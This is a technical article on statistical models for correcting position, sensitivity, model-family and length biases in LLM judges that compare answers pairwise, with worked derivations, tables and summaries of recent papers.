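Any triangle also works, even if the judge sees each pair in only one order, because three steps of +1 or −1 can't add up to zero. In the script that always shows the older model first, the walk from A to B to C and back to A has steps of −1, −1 and +1, which total −1. Without position bias, A's log-odds against B plus B's log-odds against C would equal A's log-odds against C. The observed values are −0.5, −0.5 and 0, so the first two add up to −1 instead of 0. This difference implies that b is 1, and the fit then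 recovers the true scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 from the data that produced the backwards ranking.

The condition fails in a common design, where a developer compares several new models with several old ones, never compares two models from the same group, and always shows the new model first. Every cycle alternates between new and old models, so its steps cancel. A position effect of 1 produces the same verdicts as a quality advantage of 1 for every new model. The developer can still rank the new models against each other, but can't tell whether they are better than the old ones. Reversing the order in some comparisons solves the problem, as does comparing two new models with each other, which creates a triangle.

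Swapped pairs are much better than triangles, though, partly because they estimate b more precisely. When win rates are near even, a triangle takes about nine times as many verdicts to reach the same precision, because the errors in three separate log-odds add up.

The other is that a triangle relies on the Bradley-Terry formula being right. No set of scores fits the earlier percentages (60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 80% for B over C), which involved no position bias. Suppose the judge always saw A first, and saw B before C. The order-term model then fits the data perfectly, but it estimates a large bias (b = 1.39) when there is none, and it ranks A last although A won most of its comparisons with each of the others. With swapped pairs, the analyst would see that the order makes no difference.

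Estimating b when there is no bias can also make the results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated an unbiased judge and tried to find the best few items with a limited number of comparisons. A plain model found 86% of them, while a model with terms for position and other biases found 79%.

### Why averaging the two orders does not restore the model

A simpler remedy, swap-and-average, is to get a verdict in each order and average the two. Counting inconsistent pairs as ties is equivalent, since each answer then gets half a win. Averaging stops the bias from favouring either answer, so equally good answers each get 50% of the wins. Cai and colleagues prove that the better answer of any pair still wins more than half.

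But averaging distorts the distances. A wins 82% of the time in one order and 38% in the other, for an average of 60%. The log-odds of 60% are 0.40, not 0.5. The correct gap is the average of the two log-odds, and converting probabilities to log-odds is not a linear operation, so averaging first gives a different answer. The size of the distortion depends on the gap:

| True gap | Log-odds after averaging, b = 1 | Log-odds after averaging, b = 2 |
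|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 2.74 |

The log-odds of the averaged verdicts no longer add along a chain, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. If A's true score is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's, then A's log-odds against C should be twice its log-odds against B. With b = 2, A's log-odds are 1.05 against B and 2.74 against C, where additivity would give 2.10. Cai and colleagues prove that whenever b is not zero and the comparisons include a triangle, no set of scores reproduces the averaged verdicts, except for coincidental values of the true scores.

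The misfit is often small. With b = 1 and gaps of 0.5 and 1, the averaged log-odds are 0.395 and 0.802, so the second is within 0.012 of twice the first. Over a narrow range of gaps, averaging mostly shrinks the distances by a similar factor, which also makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Liu and colleagues show that a small position effect shifts the fitted scores only in proportion to b² when the display order is balanced, but can shift them in proportion to b when it is not. The order has to be balanced for each judge and each pair, so giving every model the first slot equally often overall is not enough.

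Another option is to discard the pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. If the verdicts are independent, a Bradley-Terry model fits the remaining ones perfectly, on a doubled scale. In the example, A wins both times on 31% of pairs and loses both times on 11%. The log-odds among these consistent pairs are exactly 1, twice the true gap, and b cancels out whatever its size. However, the analyst loses the other 58% of the data. The independence is also doubtful. Capable judges nearly always give the same verdict when a prompt is repeated, so whatever sways a judge about a particular pair probably affects its verdicts in both orders.

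Fitting the order-term model to the individual verdicts avoids both problems, provided the analyst recorded which answer came first. Many logs keep only the winner and the loser, so the analyst cannot estimate b from them.

### How well the correction works

Cai and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with ten items and four judges. One item of each pair came first 75% of the time. Most judges had a position effect b between 0.3 and 1.2 in size, usually favouring the first slot. With 20,000 verdicts, the typical error in the estimated b was 0.04. Leaving out the order term, which sets b to zero, raised the error to 0.68 and made the score estimates worse.

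In a harder simulation, each judge had an extra random preference on each pair, which the model doesn't include. The error in b fell from 0.37 with 400 verdicts to 0.11 with 12,800.

A test on real verdicts used the five judges most sensitive to answer order on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2. It kept all the verdicts in one display order but only 5% of the swapped ones, and measured how well the fitted scores predicted held-out human votes. A plain Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled verdicts predicted these votes much worse than it did with balanced data. Adding eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of its content, made the pooled fit worse still and also hurt the version of the proposed method without an order term. The full method remained stable on all three benchmarks.

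It also remained stable on Chatbot Arena as they reduced the share of swapped verdicts to zero. The cycle condition explains how this is possible: the data cover 189 of the 190 possible pairs of models, so there are plenty of triangles. (*DIAL* also adjusts the judges' scores with a small number of human votes, so these results do not isolate the order term completely.)

### Is the position effect constant?

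The model assumes that a judge has the same b for every pair. But many researchers suspect that judges choose by position when they can't tell which answer is better, which would make b larger for close pairs. Shi and colleagues found that judges were much less consistent when the competing models were close in quality.

However, a constant b predicts this too. The table assumes that b is 1 for every pair and that the two verdicts are independent:

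| True gap | Same winner in both orders | Net lean to the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 46 points |
| 1 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 71% | 22 points |
| 3 | 87% | 10 points |

The bonus for the first slot is constant, but it rarely changes the verdict when one answer is far better. Shi and colleagues' measure of quality also exaggerates the pattern. They used each model's win rate against a baseline and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win, so inconsistent verdicts automatically pull a model's win rate toward 50%. For example, a model can reach a win rate of 90% only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of its pairs.

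Zarei and colleagues also favor the fallback explanation, but their evidence is mixed. Pairs on which judges picked the same slot in both orders were hardly more alike than the others (average text similarity 0.876 against 0.868). Text similarity is a poor guide to similar quality, however, since a single factual error can make one of two nearly identical summaries worse. When Zarei and colleagues let judges declare a tie and had them assess each criterion first, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44–65%. This remedy is useful, but it would probably help whether or not b is constant.

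A better test would show the judge each pair in both orders and compare how often it picks the first slot both times with how often it picks the second slot both times. If its verdicts are independent, a position bias of b makes this ratio e^(2b) whatever the gap in quality, or about 7.4 when b is 1. If the ratio rose as the answers got closer in quality, that would be evidence that b rises too.

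The evidence that b varies with the prompt and the task is stronger. Zarei and colleagues changed only whether the news article came before or after the two summaries. With the article last, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.6 times as likely to pick the second slot both times as to pick the first slot both times. With the article first, it was 52 times as likely to pick the first slot both times as the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The changes between MT-Bench and DevBench in the study by Shi and colleagues also suggest that b varies with the task. An analyst therefore can't measure b once for a judge and reuse it with a different prompt template or on different tasks.

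Variation in b between pairs does less damage if it is random. Cai and colleagues simulated this by adding a random amount to b for each pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1, while still fitting a single b per judge. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from about 0.98 to 0.93. The method outperformed the version without an order term at every level of variation.

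In that simulation, the variation in b was unrelated to the quality gap, so it does not test the fallback hypothesis. Suppose b is 1 for the two close pairs in the earlier triangle but 0.5 for A against C. If the judge always sees the older model first, the fitted b is 1.5 and every estimated gap between the models is twice its true size. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, the analyst can estimate a separate b for each pair, and averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives the correct gap even if b differs for every pair.

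## Judges that look unreliable because of position bias

A developer who combines verdicts from several judges wants the more skilled judges to count for more. Statistical methods can estimate each judge's reliability from the verdicts alone. But most of these methods ignore display order, so they can mistake a judge that favours one position for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones.

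### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, designed a model called Crowd-BT for paid online workers, some of whom click at random to finish quickly. Each annotator k has a number η_k, the probability of reporting the true preference and not its reverse:

P(k prefers i to j) = η_k · σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) · σ(s_j − s_i).

If η_k is 1, the model is Bradley-Terry. If η_k is 0.5, the probability is 50% for every pair, so the annotator's verdicts have no effect on the scores. If η_k is 0, the annotator always reports the opposite of the truth, and the fit reverses those verdicts before using them.

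The method needs no answer key because it checks each annotator against scores estimated from all the verdicts. Annotators who often contradict those scores get a lower η, which moves the scores toward everyone else's verdicts. The process repeats until the estimates stop changing.

This works only if most annotators are better than chance. Reversing the sign of every score and replacing each η with 1 − η leaves all the probabilities the same, so we can't tell from the verdicts which of the two solutions is right. Chen and colleagues simulated a crowd with an average η of one third. Crowd-BT ordered only 11% of pairs correctly when every annotator was initially treated as perfect, but 90% when the starting values came from each annotator's record on five pairs with known answers.

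The gain was small on real data. In one test, 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of how hard passages from 491 documents were to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for a plain Bradley-Terry fit. Most of these annotators were good, so there was little to correct.

### Biased annotators counted as random

Suppose an annotator always picks the item on the left. If the sides are random, the choices match the true preference about half the time, so Crowd-BT estimates an η near 0.5. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, pointed out that Crowd-BT therefore treats biased workers as random and learns nothing from their answers. That does no harm if the annotator never looks at the items, but many people judge on merit most of the time and fall back on position when tired or unsure. Crowd-BT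 then gives less weight to all their answers, including those based on merit.

Their alternative, factorBT, models the bias directly:

P(k prefers i to j) = c_k · σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − c_k) · σ(r_k · x).

Here c_k is the probability that annotator k judges on merit. Otherwise the annotator reacts to irrelevant features, such as which item is on the left or what background an item has. The list x has one entry per feature, which is +1 if only item i has the feature, −1 if only item j has it, and 0 if both or neither do. The numbers in r_k describe how strongly the annotator reacts to each feature.

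Bugakova and colleagues added fake annotators to the reading-difficulty data, up to one for every real annotator. The fake annotators always chose the left passage. Only factorBT kept its accuracy. It was also the most accurate method on the original data, which suggests that the real annotators had some position bias.

Bugakova and colleagues also ran a test with two kinds of fake annotators comparing pages of search results from Google and Yandex. Half always chose the left page, and the other half always chose Yandex. Crowd-BT was more stable than factorBT in this test, even though Crowd-BT has no terms for bias. They do not establish why.

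### Judge sensitivity

The models for LLM judges that appeared in 2026 measure reliability differently. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge a sensitivity γ_k that multiplies the gap in latent scores:

log-odds of judge k preferring i to j = γ_k · (s_i − s_j).

A judge with a sensitivity of 2 favours the better answer twice as strongly, in log-odds, as one with a sensitivity of 1. A judge with a sensitivity of 0 chooses at random.

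This model differs from Crowd-BT mainly on easy pairs. When the quality gap between two answers is 1, an annotator with η = 0.8 picks the better one 64% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.6 picks it 65% of the time. At a gap of 4, the judge picks it 92% of the time but the annotator only 79%, because the annotator still flips some choices when the better answer is obvious. Xu and colleagues argue that sensitivity suits LLM judges better, because these judges rarely give deliberately wrong answers but differ in how well they notice small differences in quality.

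The verdicts determine the sensitivities only relative to each other. Doubling every score and halving every sensitivity leaves the verdict probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale. At least two items must also differ in quality for the sensitivities to be determined, because a sensitivity multiplied by a gap of zero has no effect.

The fit gives more weight to sensitive judges. When two answers are nearly equal, the information one verdict provides about the gap between them is proportional to γ_k², so a judge with half the sensitivity needs four times as many verdicts to achieve the same precision.

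Xu and colleagues tested their model on 45 language models and 18 judges. When they used data from only two strong judges and six weak ones, learning the sensitivities raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. But this comparison favours their model, because the reference was the same model fitted to the full data. In a fairer test, they compared rankings of 20 models on Chatbot Arena with the ranking from human votes. The correlation was 0.996 with learned sensitivities and 0.970 without.

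BT-σ, from *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses nearly the same formula. It divides the gap by a number σ_k (unrelated to the function σ), so 1/σ_k is the judge's sensitivity. The main difference is that BT-σ uses the probability the judge assigns to each answer, while most methods use only the final choice. It therefore needs access to the model's internal outputs, which closed models usually don't provide.

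The tests covered three benchmarks: SummEval (news summaries), Topical-Chat (chat replies) and NovelEval (the relevance of passages to a question). The scores below are for eight small open-weight judges on the first two. They are rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four aspects of quality:

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, no model | 45.2 | 54.6 |
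| Bradley-Terry on choices | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Bradley-Terry on probabilities | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Crowd-BT | 48.4 | not tested |
| BT-σ on choices | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| BT-σ on probabilities | 50.5 | 59.8 |

Learned sensitivities add 1 to 3 points here and also helped on NovelEval. BT-σ beats Crowd-BT on SummEval, but the two perform equally well when BT-σ also uses only the choices, so its advantage there comes from the probabilities, not from how it models reliability.

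On SummEval, the estimated sensitivities had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge agreed with humans on its own, and 0.90 with how rarely it contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. BT-σ therefore rewards consistency more directly than accuracy. Qian and colleagues warn that if most judges consistently share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the method can't distinguish them from a majority that is right.

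Sensitivity also can't describe judges who disagree about what is good. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers to a coding question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert scores them 1, 0.5 and −1.5, while two general-purpose judges each score them −0.5, 1.25 and −0.75. Pooling the verdicts gives A only a 31% chance of beating B. No set of positive sensitivities can fit these scores, because the expert ranks A above B and the other two judges rank B above A.

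Their model adds a second term:

log-odds of judge k preferring i to j = γ_k · (μ_i − μ_j) + U_k · (V_i − V_j).

The consensus scores μ are the average of the judges' scores. The second term describes what remains. V_i measures some other property of the answer, and U_k measures how much judge k likes that property. In the example, all three judges have a sensitivity of 1, so the second term accounts for all of their disagreement. The consensus still ranks B first because two of the three judges do. The model shows that the expert disagrees, but an analyst needs outside knowledge to decide that the expert is right.

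None of these three models has a term for display order. Qian and colleagues do collect both orders and average the probabilities before fitting.

### Why position bias looks like low sensitivity

In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues show that leaving out the order term makes a position-biased judge look less sensitive than it is, and they work out by how much. Take a judge with sensitivity γ and position effect b, and let x be the amount by which one answer's score exceeds the other's. The judge picks that answer with probability σ(γx + b) when it comes first and σ(γx − b) when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, the average is

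m(x) = ½ · [σ(γx + b) + σ(γx − b)].

Equal answers each win half the time, so m(0) = ½. A model without an order term estimates sensitivity from how quickly m rises as x moves away from zero.

1. The slope of σ at any point is p(1 − p), where p is the probability there.
2. At x = 0, p is σ(b) in one order and 1 − σ(b) in the other. Both give the same p(1 − p), so the slope of m is γ · σ(b) · (1 − σ(b)).
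3. Let D be the judge's net preference for the first slot when the answers are equally good: the probability of picking the first minus the probability of picking the second. Then σ(b) = (1 + D)/2 and 1 − σ(b) = (1 − D)/2.
4. Multiplying these gives (1 − D²)/4, so the slope of m is γ(1 − D²)/4.
5. An unbiased judge with sensitivity g has a slope of g/4. The model without an order term therefore estimates g = γ(1 − D²).

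Suppose a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time. Then D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 1 − D² = 0.36, so the judge appears to have 36% of its true sensitivity. A small advantage in quality barely changes its verdicts because position nearly determines them in either order.

| First slot chosen between equal answers | D | Share of sensitivity left |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 84% |
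| 80% | 0.6 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |

Mild position bias does little damage, but the loss grows quickly once the judge picks the first slot more than about 80% of the time. An equally strong bias toward the second slot has the same effect, because D is squared.

Balancing the display order can't fix this, because the derivation already assumes balanced orders. Swap-and-average doesn't fix it either, because the average of the two verdicts has the same expected value m(x), so the fit gives the same reduced slope. The same is true of BT-σ, which averages both orders first.

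The formula is exact only when the two answers are equally good. The loss is smaller when the gap in quality is larger, as the earlier table of averaged log-odds showed. Liu and colleagues prove that with balanced orders and known scores, the estimated sensitivity is always above zero, but it is below the true sensitivity whenever b is not zero.

With a single judge, the shrinkage mostly changes the unit of the scale, which is arbitrary. With several judges, each judge's sensitivity shrinks by a different factor, and the model treats this variation as differences in skill.

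Unbalanced orders can raise or lower the estimated sensitivity. For a judge with γ = 1 and b = 1, and gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate is about 0.80 if the better answer comes first in half of the comparisons. It falls to 0.53 if that share is 40% and rises to 1.08 if the share is 60%.

The reduced weight is correct when the orders are random and nobody recorded them. A verdict from a judge with D = 0.8 then contains only 13% (0.36²) as much information about a close pair as one from an equally sensitive judge without bias. Recording the order and including it in the model raises this to 36%, so the analyst needs about 2.8 times as many verdicts as from the unbiased judge, instead of 7.7 times as many.

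### Tests on real judges

OSCAR estimates the scores, sensitivities and biases together:

log-odds of the first answer winning = γ_k · (s_first − s_second) + b_k + length term + family term.

The length term allows for judges that favour longer answers, and the family term for judges that favour models from their own developer's family. Liu and colleagues tested it on 65,208 verdicts released by Xu and colleagues, from four datasets with 10 to 20 judges each.

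A test of the 1 − D² formula used the dataset with 45 models and 18 judges. It estimated the models' scores and each judge's position effect from 594 questions. It then held these fixed and estimated each judge's sensitivity from 198 other questions, once without the position effect and once with it. The formula predicts the ratio between the two sensitivity estimates.

| Judge | D | Sensitivity without position effect | Sensitivity with position effect | Ratio | Predicted ratio |
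|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.26 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.71 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The ratio was finite and positive for 15 judges. Sensitivity rose for 14 of them, though only six of the increases were statistically clear. The correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99.

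Both estimates come from the same verdicts, and when the gaps are small and the orders are balanced, their ratio must be close to 1 − D² whatever the judges do. The test therefore shows that real gaps are small enough for the approximation to work, but it isn't independent evidence that the corrected sensitivities are right.

The three judges left out were the most biased, with D above 0.9. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picks the first answer almost every time. Xu and colleagues had estimated its sensitivity at 0.046, compared with 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, and described its verdicts as close to random noise. The verdicts are actually very predictable, but they contain little information about quality because nearly all of them favor the first answer. When the position effect was included, the judge's estimated sensitivity was zero.

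Across eight of these judges, the sensitivities that Xu and colleagues published are lower for judges that use the two slots more unevenly (rank correlation −0.98). Position bias can't explain all of the low sensitivities, because Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3n E4B roughly double in sensitivity after the correction but remain well below the strongest judges, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changes. Weak judges also tend to be biased, so an analyst has to estimate both sensitivity and position bias to know which problem a judge has.

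Swap-and-average did not fix the problem, as the theory predicts. With averaging, Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity was 54% of its corrected value, and Gemma 3n E4B's was 71%. The median across the 15 judges was 93%, so averaging is adequate for most judges but poor for the most biased ones.

Adding the order term also improved predictions of verdicts on prompts that the model had not seen. Log loss measures the quality of such predictions. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.693.

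| Dataset | Sensitivities only | Sensitivities and order | Full OSCAR | All bias terms, equal sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45-model dataset | 0.623 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.488 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 0.522 | 0.537 |

The order term reduces log loss by 14–23%. The last column suggests that it matters more than the sensitivities, because a model with biases but equal sensitivity for all judges predicts far better than one that learns sensitivities but ignores biases.

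However, these figures measure how well the model predicts the judges, not whether its scores are closer to the truth. A judge that always picks the first answer is easy to predict once the model knows the order. Liu and colleagues tested the scores against 1,689 human votes on the same MT-Bench answers. Scores fitted with the order term predicted the votes better, but log loss fell only from 0.569 to 0.560, or about 1.5%.

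The correction can still change decisions. If a developer dropped the three least sensitive judges from a panel, the order term would change which judges were dropped on every dataset except Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, two of the three would be different. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rises from 19th to 15th of 20 judges and would be kept.

Adding an order term also changes the winner on MT-Bench from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which had been second. The ranking of all six models from the LLM judges' verdicts then matches the ranking from human votes. This is encouraging, but the only change is a swap between two neighbours in a short list.

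### Verdicts that share a prompt

Error bars can be misleading even when the scores are correct. Xu and colleagues calculate theirs assuming that judges' errors are independent once the scores and sensitivities are known. But several judges often see the same two answers to the same prompt. If the weaker model happens to write an unusually good answer, 20 judges may all vote for it, and those votes together provide little more evidence about the two models in general than a single vote would.

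If any two verdicts on the same prompt have correlation r, the variance of the average of m verdicts is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be if they were independent. With five verdicts and a correlation of 0.25, this factor is 2, so their average is as precise as the average of 2.5 independent verdicts. The MT-Bench data have 9,706 verdicts on 80 prompts, or about 121 per prompt, so even a weak correlation makes the variance of a prompt's average much larger.

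Liu and colleagues use prompt-clustered confidence intervals, which treat the prompt as the independent unit:

1. They fit the model as usual.
2. For each verdict, they calculate how strongly it pulls on each estimate. This is the difference between the verdict and its predicted probability, multiplied by the effect of a small change in that estimate on the predicted log-odds.
3. They add up the pulls within each prompt.
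4. They calculate the standard errors from how much these totals vary between prompts.

The intervals widen when verdicts on a prompt err in the same direction, because their pulls add up instead of partly cancelling as they would if the errors were independent. The analyst doesn't need to know how strong the dependence is or what causes it. But the method needs many prompts, and more than the model has parameters. With 20 judges and six models, the scores, sensitivities, position effects and length effects total 64 parameters, which leaves little margin on MT-Bench's 80 prompts.

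A simulation tested the intervals on eight models and five judges. Every judge voted on every prompt, and their errors were partly shared. The simulation used between 1,000 and 10,000 verdicts, with 100 runs at each size. A correct 95% interval contains the true win probability in 95% of cases.

| Model | Intervals | Share that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | clustered by prompt | 94.4–95.2% |
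| OSCAR | assume independent verdicts | 82.8–84.1% |
| Sensitivities only | clustered by prompt | 55.3%, falling to 36.3% with more data |

Clustering widens the intervals but doesn't move their centres, so a model that omits the biases still centres its intervals on the wrong value. The narrower those intervals are, the less often they contain the true value. When Liu and colleagues removed the biases from the simulation, the simple model's clustered intervals contained the true value 95.6% of the time. The simulated judges followed OSCAR's own formula, so coverage with real judges could be lower, for instance if a judge's position effect varies between prompts.

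Clustering by prompt also assumes that prompts are independent. If all the judges share a taste that affects their verdicts on every prompt, that taste doesn't make the totals vary, so the intervals don't reflect it.

### When judges and models share a family

LLM judges may favour answers from their own model family, which is why OSCAR has a family term. But if all the judges and models come from the same two families, the verdicts aren't enough to distinguish favouritism from quality.

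Suppose each family supplies one model and one judge, both judges have a sensitivity of 1, and neither has a position or length bias. Each judge prefers its own family's model with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time. Two explanations fit equally well:

- The models are equally good, and each judge gives its own family a bonus of 1.
- Model 1 is better by 1, judge 1 is fair, and judge 2 gives its own family a bonus of 2.

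In the second explanation, judge 2's log-odds for its own model are −1 + 2 = 1, as observed. Infinitely many other explanations also fit, because any increase in model 1's advantage can be offset by a smaller bonus from judge 1 and a larger one from judge 2. An unbiased judge would give model 1 a 50% chance under the first explanation and a 73% chance under the second.

Swapping the display order doesn't help, and neither does collecting more verdicts of the same kind. Liu and colleagues prove that the problem remains with any number of judges and models, as long as they all belong to the two families. Comparisons between models from the same family are unaffected because their family term is zero. The software still returns a score for every model because the fitting procedure includes a small penalty on large values, which singles out one of the equally good solutions.

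A judge from a third family whose models aren't in the comparison can resolve the ambiguity, because it can't favour its own family. This works only if the judge doesn't prefer one of the two families for another reason, such as having been trained on that family's answers. Otherwise the developer needs some human votes on pairs with one answer from each of the two families.

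## Judges that reward elaborate answers

Many judges favour answers that are long, heavily formatted or full of authoritative-sounding detail. The usual remedy is to add the feature to the regression as a presentation covariate, like the order term for position bias. The order term works because a judge can see the same two answers in either order. But an answer normally comes in only one length, which undermines this remedy.

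### Adding length to the regression

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a baseline model. Developers could raise a model's score simply by making it wordier. To prevent this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression with three terms:

log-odds of the model beating the baseline = model term + φ · tanh(d) + instruction term.

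Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to it. The function tanh levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The instruction term accounts for tasks on which the baseline does unusually well or badly. Setting the length term to zero gives a prediction of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

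Correcting for length made the benchmark much harder to game. Before the correction, the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, it won 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

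Developers can exploit this method, however. Suppose a developer cuts a model's answers to a few characters, except where they are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model now loses whenever its answer is short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. Applied to GPT-4's answers, this trick gave a win rate of 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on φ, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. Both fits used the same verdicts, so only the penalty changed how much of the failure was attributed to low quality rather than length.

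Chatbot Arena's style control does the same for human votes, with terms for length, headers, bold text and lists. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that length had the largest effect of these. After the correction, GPT-4o mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) used methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities through tests. They combined a Bradley-Terry model that has terms for position, length and model family with a model of graded scores that allows for some raters being stricter than others. On MT-Bench, they estimated a length effect of 0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268) and a bonus of 0.411 for models from the judge's own family. They conclude that such a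 model "separates ability from evaluator artefact" and that more data cannot do this.

In all three cases, the regression can estimate a length coefficient because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. But the coefficient measures how strongly length is associated with winning, and this association is a bias only if the longer answers are no better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *sentiment control*, a later extension to the tone of answers, comes with the same warning.

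### Why comparisons can't separate quality from a taste for elaboration

The problem is worse when each item has a fixed level of elaboration, as when a developer has 30 candidate answers to one prompt and wants to keep the best five. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that the comparisons then contain no information about the judge's bias toward elaboration.

Let x_i be 1 if answer i is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and let c be the judge's taste for elaboration. Leaving out the position effect, the model is

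log-odds of i beating j = s_i − s_j + c(x_i − x_j).

Now pick any number δ. Replace every score s_i with s_i + δx_i, and replace c with c − δ. The log-odds become

(s_i + δx_i) − (s_j + δx_j) + (c − δ)(x_i − x_j)

= s_i − s_j + δ(x_i − x_j) + (c − δ)(x_i − x_j)

= s_i − s_j + c(x_i − x_j).

The δ terms cancel, so every pair has the same win probabilities as before. This is true of each comparison separately, which means that neither more comparisons nor a better choice of pairs can help. The verdicts determine only each answer's apparent score, s_i + c·x_i, up to the usual constant. (The position effect is still identifiable.)

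Take three answers, where A and C are terse and B is elaborate. Suppose the judge prefers B to A 62% of the time, A to C 73% of the time and B to C 82% of the time. The apparent scores are then 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Judge's taste c | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | B |
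| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | A |

B could be the best answer, the middle one or the worst. The verdicts do show that A is better than C, because both are terse and the judge's preference for elaborate answers affects them equally.

The researchers say their theorem would not surprise a psychometrician. Statisticians have long known that if every item gets its own free score, the effect of a fixed property of the items can't be separated from those scores. The new point is that people who correct LLM judges often report c as a measurement.

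The proof also applies to reward models. A flexible reward model can compute an answer's length from its text, so its score can include any preference for length, just as the separate scores do here.

Part of the psychometric proposal has the same problem. Katoch and colleagues say their MT-Bench verdicts came from GPT-4. As in the earlier two-family example, pairwise verdicts from a single judge can't distinguish a family bonus of 0.411 from better models in that family. Their fit also includes graded scores of single answers, but these would answer the question only if GPT-4 were known to grade single answers fairly. Their length effect is better supported because length varies between prompts, although it could still include real differences in quality. Katoch and colleagues note that nobody has yet checked at scale whether corrected scores track the ability they are supposed to measure.

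### Several judges reveal only the differences between them

Adding judges with different tastes seems a natural way out. If judge k has taste c_k, the model becomes

log-odds of judge k preferring i to j = s_i − s_j + c_k(x_i − x_j).

The same substitution works if we subtract δ from every judge's taste. This doesn't change the differences between tastes, so the data can determine those differences but not the overall level.

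Suppose a second judge compares the three answers and prefers A to B 62% of the time, the reverse of the first judge. The first judge's taste for elaboration must then be 1 higher than the second's. The second judge may be fair and the first may have a taste of 1, in which case A is the best answer, or the first may be fair and the second may dislike elaboration, in which case B is the best. Allowing the judges to differ in sensitivity doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because subtracting γ_k·δ from each taste has the same effect.

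Differences between judges are still useful for choosing one. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found, for example, that three models had a length bias that a fourth, Skywork, lacked. But if all the judges on a panel rewarded elaboration equally, comparing them would show no differences, and an analyst could easily mistake that for a lack of bias.

This limit also applies to methods that are claimed to recover each annotator's bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) presents one of them, BARP (Bias-Aware Ranker from Pairwise comparisons), as a way to correct for prejudice against groups of people. In BARP, each annotator has a bias that is added to the score of everyone in one group. The formula is the one above, with x_i marking group membership.

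In simulations, BARP recovered the individual biases accurately, and its ranking stayed close to the truth even when the whole crowd was biased in the same direction. But the simulations drew the true scores of both groups from the same distribution. BARP assumes that the groups are equal, so it should be expected to do well on such data. Ferrara lists this assumption among the limitations.

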